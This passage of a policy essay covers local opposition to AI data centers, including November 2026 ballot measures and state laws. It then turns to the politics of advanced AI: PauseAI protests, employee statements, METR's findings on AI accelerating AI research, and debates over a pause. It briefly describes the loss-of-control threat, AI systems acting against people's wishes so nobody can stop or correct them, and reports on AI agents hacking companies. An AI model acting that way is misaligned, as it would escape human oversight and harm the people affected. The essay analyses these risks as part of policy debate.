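Miklian found early restrictions less effective where residents had already organized, after expecting them to be most effective there. Builders had started on 17 of the 71 projects in counties with a recorded opposition action before the restriction, but on only one of the 39 in counties without one. After adjustment, the difference was 18.8 percentage points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

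Miklian suggests that residents may have moved faster because of permit applications. When a developer files one, residents have a specific project to oppose, and they demand a moratorium. But the council often applies the moratorium only to new applications, partly because a permit gives the developer rights under the rules in force when it was issued. The project that prompted the demand then continues under the old rules.

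In Birmingham, Alabama, the council voted unanimously on March 3, 2026, to pause new applications for large data centers for 180 days, but two projects already in permitting could proceed. Independence, Missouri, likewise exempted a project under review. Residents in both cities had organized before construction, but too late for the pause to cover those projects. They did gain time to influence the rules for later projects.

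People may also protest most against projects that look likely to go ahead, and ignore vague proposals that would have failed anyway. The records of protest are also poor. When AI models checked excerpts for 100 records from a tracker of opposition groups, they found full evidence for the named group in only seven and partial evidence in ten. Some of the 39 projects may therefore have faced unrecorded protests. The timing of applications could plausibly explain the result, but these data cannot confirm it.

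The paper's abstract also makes some claims that its results do not support:

| Claim in the abstract | Result in the paper |
| --- | --- |
| Voters rejected all 42 data center proposals on the November 2026 ballot | Voters rejected 13 measures that favored data centers and approved 29 restrictions |
| Restrictions spread strongly between neighboring counties | Among neighbors that shared an opposition group, the estimate rests on five adoptions and its interval includes zero |
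| Access to local news leads to more successful resistance | In the five months after the announcement month, 11 of 82 counties with news coverage adopted a restriction, as did 10 of 82 without it |

### Acting before anyone has applied

More than half of the counties with restrictions, 256 of 445, had no recorded data center project. Some may have had private inquiries that the inventory missed. Even so, many councils apparently adopted restrictions before a developer had bought land or filed anything, when refusing was easiest.

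Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples of places that paused data centers even though none had been proposed there. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause because developers had approached nearby towns. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because its water supply was limited.

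These places could act early without having to guess what a data center would do, because the harms were already familiar from data centers elsewhere. Collingridge thought early opponents of a technology usually lack such knowledge, and residents of the first towns to host big data centers did lack it. But nobody can tell how much such an early restriction achieved, since perhaps no developer would have come.

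### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 of the results went against data centers, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article from the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a proposal to require review of certain developments, including data centers.

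Other counts differ because they cover different measures or dates. Miklian lists 42 questions in eight states, with the same 13 defeats but 29 restrictions, and evidently leaves out Harwood. McCauley counts 47 measures from the start of the year to November 13, of which 46 went against data centers. Four more votes scheduled for December would bring that total to 51. Montminy's early November count of 50 measures in 13 states includes only three of the December votes.

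In Miklian's count, support for the restrictive side ranged from 60 to 88 percent, with a median of 77 percent. Of the 38 places that could be matched with 2024 presidential election results, 29 had voted Republican.

These voters were not typical of the whole country. Residents had petitioned to get 31 of the 38 measures on Ballotpedia's September list onto the ballot, so most were in places where opponents had already organized. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the 41 November measures were in Ohio. Some of the measures were only advisory. But opponents seem to have wide support in Ohio, where 71 percent of people in an October poll favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

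Data centers were also an issue in larger races. In ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), the Associated Press reported that campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centers. By Data Center Watch's count, 32 of the 34 winners in the governors' races already called supported tighter rules, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. But the Associated Press cautioned that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. Democrats did well across the country in 2026, and many would have won without the issue. Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

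Politicians may respond even if few votes depend on the issue. David Crowley, a Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent pressured him, then supported one. In Utah, the president of the state senate and two county commissioners lost their seats partly because of a proposed data center in Box Elder County, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

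### Can states overrule the towns?

American states can usually take powers away from local governments, and Miklian notes that they have done so more often as cities have tried new policies. A state that wants data centers could in principle cancel every local ban at once. Developers have also begun to sue over local refusals, according to TechRadar.

Several states, however, have moved in the other direction. South Dakota passed a law barring the state from limiting local governments' authority to regulate or ban data centers (MultiState, 2026), though a later legislature could repeal it. A Georgia bill would override local governments to stop construction, barring them from issuing permits for new data centers until March 2027 (Carrier Management, 2026).

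Lawmakers in at least 15 states have introduced bills to pause data center approvals. New York's legislature voted in June 2026 for a one-year halt on state permits for data centers that use more than 20 megawatts, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature. New York then became the first state with such a moratorium, and Texas halted new data center connections to its grid until an audit is complete (McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026)).

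By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and state lawmakers hesitant to follow New York. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium because it made no exception for a data center planned in Jay, on the site of a mill that closed in 2023 (Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*). Jay had lost its mill and could expect an economic boost, which made its data center more like the energy projects that some of the communities McAdam studied had welcomed.

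States have also become less eager to subsidize data centers. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026), who tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, found that about 32 percent of those he reviewed in 2025 would have created or increased incentives for the industry, compared with 11 percent of the newer bills.

### Projects can move elsewhere

Companies have long won tax breaks from officials by threatening to build elsewhere. That threat has little force against residents who want the company to leave. But if the company does leave, another town may get the noise and the demand for water. Miklian did not follow rejected developers to their next sites, so the study cannot show how many of the blocked projects were later built elsewhere.

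Developers have plenty of other places to try. Only 445 of the 3,222 counties and similar areas in the study, or 14 percent, have restrictions, and many of those restrictions cover a single city or township. The largest American technology companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centers, according to Fortune (2026), so they can afford to look for another site. But good sites also need power, and a move can delay a developer by months.

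Blocking a single data center, like blocking a single mine or reactor, doesn't stop the technology. But towns like Superior are adopting restrictions because they expect rejected or expanding projects to come to them next. If enough other towns do the same, developers will find it harder to move their projects.

### Is the complaint about AI?

Most opponents talk about resources and local decisions more than about AI itself. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers into for, against and neutral, then grouped the arguments against. Resource use accounted for 42.8 percent, and secrecy and disputes over siting for 34.2 percent. Political opposition to data centers made up 13 percent, and the accountability of politicians and companies 8 percent.

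Reddit users are not a representative sample, and the first figure may be too high because the researchers told the model to count concern about water, electricity or cost as opposition. But a 2026 Pew survey that they cite also found more concern than approval. In that survey, 39 percent of Americans thought data centers harmed the environment, while 4 percent saw an environmental benefit. On home energy costs, 38 percent thought data centers raised them and 6 percent saw a benefit.

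Dislike of AI may still make people more willing to believe the worst about a data center. Fortune reports that only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centers live near one. A petition against one project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the spring of 2026. On Reddit, posts with emotional or provocative political framing attracted the most engagement, while discussion of water and power was scattered across less popular threads.

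The mix of complaints affects what would satisfy opponents. A developer can pay for its own power lines, use less water and publish its plans before the council votes. Two days after the November elections, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds, and Crowley was considering rules in Wisconsin to protect households from the cost of powering data centers. Measures like these could win over residents worried about their bills, even if the data center runs software that replaces office workers in the same town.

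## What does this imply for the politics of advanced AI?

The leading AI companies want to build systems that can do most expert work, including the research that produces better AI. Some of their staff fear that people will lose control of such systems, meaning the systems would act against people's wishes and nobody could stop or correct them.

These dangers are separate. A lawyer could lose her career to AI that does exactly as it is told.

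### Who would lose, and who could act?

| Predictor | AI that does most expert work | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of each person's loss | A salary and perhaps a career | Possibly their life |
| Concentration | Heavy for each expert, but spread over many occupations | The same for everyone |
| Certainty | Many exposed workers expect to keep their jobs or gain | Experts disagree widely about the risk |
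| Standing organizations | Unions for a minority, and professional societies that rarely bargain | Campaign groups, many of them new and small |
| Possible trigger event | Sudden layoffs that an employer openly blames on AI | An AI system causing a disaster |
| Who can grant the demand | Employers and legislatures | A few companies, and probably several governments |

Experts whose jobs are at risk have more to lose than today's office workers but face the same obstacles to mobilizing. Loss of control over AI is a more unusual case because the possible harm is enormous, which should make people act, but nobody has a bigger stake than anyone else.

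Suppose that a $100 million campaign would cut the risk of human extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, and that a million people could pay for it by giving $100 each. Suppose also that each of them would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying. The campaign is worth a thousand times its price to every one of them. But one person's gift buys only a millionth of the benefit, so its value to the giver is

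$100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.10

A giver who cares about everybody else gets a very different answer. The same gift lowers the risk by one part in 100 million, and with 8 billion people alive that saves, on average,

8 billion ÷ 100 million = 80 lives

Real donors can't be nearly so sure that a campaign would work. Still, the example suggests that the first people to organize against loss of control will be those with strong moral motives, like the early critics of genetic engineering.

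Groups that want nobody to build a dangerous AI system will also have trouble finding anyone who can grant that. A nurses' union can get a hospital to limit its own use of AI, but these groups need every leading developer to hold back, in China as well as the United States.

### Most decision points are hidden

Opponents of a nuclear reactor could often learn its planned location before it was built, but companies make many of the important choices about an AI model internally, and outsiders hear about them afterward.

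| Decision point | What outsiders can usually see |
| --- | --- |
| Buying chips and securing power | Planned sites, permits and spending, often early |
| Training a model | Little until the company announces the result |
| Using the model inside the laboratory | What the company chooses to report |
| Letting AI do AI research | Occasional estimates, with some evidence withheld |
| Releasing the model | The product and any published test results |

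A model's release is the step the public sees most clearly, but by then the company may have been using the model for months. If AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, a company's internal models could also get far ahead of its public products. People who wait for the next release to judge the danger would miss the earlier decision to use the model internally.

The best public evidence on this comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal data and staff interviews, and published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), the combined test score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. METR put the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other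 assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions.

METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change. The public version of its report omits the specific evidence for that conclusion, so readers outside the company cannot check an important step of the argument.

Some rules now cover how AI companies use their own models internally. A California law signed in 2025 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In Europe, campaigners hope to extend an AI code of practice to what companies do with models internally, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Rules like these mostly inform officials and do not give the public a set date on which to object.

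### What the forecasters expect

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates to revise their forecasts. They work with the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027". Their main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI.

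All of them now expect this in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down substantially. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

The reasoning starts from how much AI is already speeding up its own development. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the speed with AI's contribution alone is

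1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the old rate. The forecasters then used several methods to project when a superhuman researcher would arrive, and got median or central dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up they inferred three months later. Such a large surprise means that the old model was badly wrong, or that METR's guess is too high, or both.

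If the November forecast is right, people who want to influence the decision to build a superhuman researcher have at most 13 months from the start of December 2026. Little on the political calendar falls in that time. The main hearing in the illustrators' lawsuit is set for September 2027, but the next congressional election is in November 2028 and Hollywood's contracts run to 2030. Even a delay of three years would leave much less time than the technologies Bauer studied took to become controversial.

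### Small marches and a surge in sign-ups

PauseAI, the best-known group campaigning to stop the development of more powerful AI, wants a global pause until researchers know how to build such systems safely. It has worked with Pull the Plug, a newer British group concerned with harm from current AI products. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes their joint march in February 2026 as an early sign of a broader coalition, with people worried about art, jobs and democracy marching beside people worried about extinction.

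| Date | Place | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Google DeepMind's London office | 2 |
| February 28, 2026 | London | More than 300 |
| September 17, 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen |
| October 20, 2026 | 50 American cities and campuses | About two dozen outside OpenAI |
| November 21, 2026 | London | About 1,000 |
| December 5, 2026 | London | Hundreds |

(The counts come, in order, from Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*; a press release from PauseAI (2026); Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*; KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026); Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*; and Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*.)

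London's marches have grown but are still tiny compared with the 80,000-person demonstration at Wackersdorf in 1986. Far more people have registered support than have marched. Foot reports that tens of thousands signed up with PauseAI's British branch within days in September 2026, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings that AI could cause human extinction. If at least 20,000 signed up, there was at most one marcher for every 20 of them among the 1,000 or so who marched in November, and some of the marchers must have come from outside that group. Many of those who signed up probably live far from London.

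In the United States, Irreplaceable organized the October walkout. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national union leaders had launched the group in August. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners that include National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change. So established organizations have begun to join, about three years after the first small groups formed. The theory of standing organizations predicts the opposite order, but these partners have members and mailing lists that the first groups lacked.

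### The employees who asked for a brake

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It launched with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and later reached 1,171. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

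The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. News reports such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this as a call to slow AI down. The signers reasoned that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, which is a collective action problem among a handful of very rich organizations.

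AI companies still need human researchers, so a strike by a large share of these employees could delay a new model more than a march of any likely size. They would lose this power once a company had a superhuman AI researcher, because it would then do better without them. Like theater musicians before sound film, they would have to act while their employers still need them, but many own shares that would lose value if they did.

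Some employees have left instead. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported that month in *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

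Coxon's warning increased PauseAI's membership more than three years of demonstrations had. A resignation is also more believable than a signature because the person resigning gives something up. But each person who leaves loses their say in internal arguments and can no longer see decisions hidden from outsiders. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio nonetheless urged safety-minded staff to go.

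### Money against regulation

The industry had begun to organize politically before most of this happened. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 and reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta was putting $65 million into state elections. The same month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

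The two efforts against stricter rules thus had

$125 million + $65 million = $190 million

before the midterm campaign had properly begun, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. Olson's theory predicts this gap but has more trouble with the $20 million, which came from a company that the safeguards would bind. Anthropic may sincerely want the rules, or expect them to burden its rivals more, or both.

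The better-funded side does not always win a vote. Opponents of data centers won nearly all the local ballots in November 2026, against companies with far more to spend. But those voters were deciding a question about their own town, and few voters have ever had a ballot measure on training AI models.

### Protest now, or prepare for a shock?

People who accept that advanced AI is dangerous still disagree about what to do. The main argument for mass protest now is that if the key decisions come in 2027, a movement that waits for clearer evidence will get it only after they have been made. Someone also has to protest first, because in Granovetter's model, people who would join a crowd of 1,000 stay home until they have seen one. Small marches can therefore be worth holding even if they change no policy. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, was one of the two people at its first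 protest.

The protests' obvious weakness is their small size. Two days after the Downing Street protest that followed the September warnings, only about two dozen people came to a rally in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, even though the story was in the news. But the number of protesters may matter less than political allies, as Kolb found when comparing antinuclear movements.

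A demand can also be too easy to meet. In February, marchers called on the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. PauseAI noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said so in principle. A promise to stop if everyone else stops doesn't constrain a company until someone can check who has stopped.

Others would put the effort into organizations that can act when a shock comes. In June 2025, the research group Social Change Lab argued in *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence) that successful movements need a shared grievance, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. The group thought AI had produced scattered protests but no movement, and stressed that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements.

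West Germany's reaction to Chernobyl supports this, since people there already had a campaign to join. The surge in PauseAI's sign-ups in September 2026 is a smaller example, because worried people needed a group to sign up with. Harrison has estimated what protest campaigns achieved, including several against technology, and has studied how Europeans stopped genetically modified crops. In 2023 he judged that protests were unlikely to win an American pause on AI soon, mainly because the protesters lacked political allies, but he thought a trigger event could change public opinion quickly.

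Preparing for a shock is a gamble on when it comes. Suppose that each month has a 5 percent chance of an event big enough to transform the politics of AI. The chance of at least one in 13 months is

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49 percent

so about half the time, the organizers would still be waiting at the end of 2027. The event might also be the disaster they wanted to prevent. Three Mile Island frightened people without killing many, if any, and reactors elsewhere were still under construction. An accident in which people permanently lost control of an AI system would leave nobody in a position to learn from it.

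### Persuade the people who decide, or give everyone else a say?

A few hundred executives, researchers and officials can see or influence most of the hidden decision points, so some campaigners concentrate on these people. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. In August, his colleagues had published proposals for pacing American developers. The biologists who asked for a pause on some gene-splicing experiments are an encouraging precedent.

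Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as did Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. It is hard to say whether the employees' statement influenced the executives, because they may already have had the same worries.

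Persuading insiders also risks producing rules that protect established companies, as the margarine taxes protected butter producers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *Axios* in December 2026. That charge is harder to answer when nobody outside the industry helped write the rules, though it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. Insiders are also likely to bargain over the dangers that worry them. An AI researcher who fears extinction has no particular reason to protect a paralegal's job, just as the dockworkers' union did not protect its second-class members.

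Another approach is to change the procedure so that people get notice, a hearing or a right to bargain before a decision, whether or not they can organize a large protest. This fits much of the history, including Hollywood's expiring contracts and the zoning meetings on data centers. Pull the Plug wants democratic oversight of AI and planned a public discussion of the results of a British citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people who hear evidence and make recommendations. Cambridge's board of residents did something similar for gene splicing.

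For advanced AI, the idea would require a company to announce that it had trained a much stronger model before using it for research. Amodei's plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before such a model helps to build the next one. Suppose a company produces a new generation every six months and has to wait 75 days each time. If it made no progress during the wait, each generation would take about eight and a half months. The real delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with older models. Outsiders would get about two and a half months to test the model and object, compared with the 12 days residents typically get before a meeting on a data center.

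A right to be heard doesn't guarantee that a group will win, as the Lake Erie unions found, and Yale's clerical workers say they never got the notice they were promised. A hearing on a secret model would also need someone who can check the company's claims about it, because otherwise the public would have only the company's account to debate. Procedures can also do harm by delaying things that people need, as critics of the rules on Golden Rice have long argued.

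### The case against a broad movement

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) sympathize with many of the complaints but think that much of the protest is aimed at the wrong thing. They argue that "AI" covers chatbots, surveillance cameras, data centers and machines that nobody has built, so an attack on AI in general has no clear target. Posters at protests show killer robots alongside figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that a law written for "AI" as a single thing would fail for the same reason.

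Some critics argue that treating AI as one frightening agent helps the companies that build it. Saying that a product might end civilization makes it look very powerful to investors. Fear also draws attention away from the people who decide how to use a particular system, such as an employer who fires staff on a computer's advice.

The complaint about targets is a good one. At the October rally outside OpenAI's office, where organizers called for a freeze on AI development, KQED reported signs demanding water for people instead of data centers. A company could meet that demand by changing its cooling system, without freezing development. But a group can avoid this problem by making a specific demand, and a pause on training more powerful models is fairly specific.

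The suspicion about motives is weaker. It may be true of some executives, but it fits badly with employees who resign, and a company that only wanted publicity would be unwise to ask for a law that lets the government block its training runs. Luccioni and LaCroix also treat superintelligence as something that may never exist. That is a risky assumption for policy, because METR found that AI is probably already speeding up AI research.

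Other critics worry that a movement would succeed and cost people the benefits of the technology. More than a billion people already use AI, and better systems might cure diseases. How much that matters depends on the size of the danger. Suppose that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year once it arrived. A pause of one year would cost 10 million lives, which as a share of everybody alive is

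10 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.125 percent

If we count only people alive today, the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the risk of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Someone who puts the total risk at one in 10,000 should therefore reject the pause, and someone who puts it at 10 percent should accept it if a year of safety work would remove even a small part of that. The harder disagreement is over whether a pause would reduce the risk at all. It might increase the risk if careful developers stopped and careless ones did not.

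A pause on new models would leave current ones in use, so people who rely on a chatbot at work could keep using it. This makes a pause a smaller demand than closing a working reactor, although opponents in the industry have a strong incentive to describe it as a ban on AI.

### Can data center opponents stand in for everyone else?

Residents near data centers form the largest organized opposition to anything connected with AI. Campaigners worried about AI itself might therefore hope to use them as a proxy constituency, a group that fights for its own reasons and slows the technology for everyone else.

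North American wheat growers helped stop Monsanto's GM wheat because they worried about losing exports. Nothing the company offered could have satisfied them while foreign buyers refused the grain, so their interest was the same as that of the anti-GM campaigners.

Residents near data centers are easier to satisfy, because a developer can address many complaints about bills, water and noise without changing the AI. Such a settlement could even speed up AI development, since a company that builds its own power plant no longer has to wait for a grid connection. Construction unions would also welcome the settlement.

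The delays that residents can cause also matter less in the short run. A large data center usually takes more than a year to build, so refusing a permit today has little effect on the computing power available for research in 2027. If computing power does become scarce, a company may ration its customers before its own researchers. Local opposition might then slow the spread of AI products but barely affect AI research, the decision point that worries the forecasters most.

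Delays to data centers could add up over several years, especially if more states follow New York. The campaigns have also taught thousands of people how to read a permit and question an official, and some of them may come to care about what the data centers are used for. Campaigners who depend on that need to reach these residents before developers do, with a demand that developers could not meet just by lowering electricity bills.

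### Which lessons from reactors and crops still hold?

| Lesson from nuclear power or GM crops | Does it apply to advanced AI? |
| --- | --- |
| A shock has more effect where a campaign already exists | Probably, if the shock leaves time to act |
| Divided politicians give opponents more room | Probably |
| Governments that have not committed themselves are easier to stop | Yes, but the United States and China are heavily committed |
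| Delay can kill a project by raising its cost | Only if demand weakens or money runs short |
| Companies drop a product when buyers refuse it | Much less, because a laboratory can use AI without selling it |
| A victory in one country can spread through trade | Rivalry may have the opposite effect |

Speed accounts for much of the difference. Seabrook took 14 years from the start of construction to operation, and Brokdorf took ten, which gave courts time to rule and utilities time to reconsider. AI developers released and replaced several generations of models in less time than either plant took to build.

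People who boycotted AI would give up something useful every day, unlike the Europeans who refused GM soy. If many paying users boycotted it anyway, a developer would lose revenue and have less money for research. But investors who expect a superhuman AI researcher within a year or two might fund the company regardless of what its chatbot earns.

Rivalry between states can keep an early victory in one country from spreading to others. Europe's refusal of GM crops gave exporters a reason to hold back, but if the United States paused AI research, China would have a reason to catch up, and American officials know this. Lifland and colleagues, however, expect that China could probably steal the methods for building a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, so racing to build one first may not stop China from getting it. They prefer a pause across the industry followed by an international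 agreement.

Such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Unlike gene splicing, the most advanced AI depends on huge numbers of specialized chips, which a few companies make with equipment from even fewer suppliers. Governments already use export licenses to control who may buy some of these chips. Monitoring where the chips go and how their owners use them is one of the few ways outsiders can learn of decisions made in secret. But export licenses don't affect any particular neighborhood, so residents' groups won't mobilize over them.
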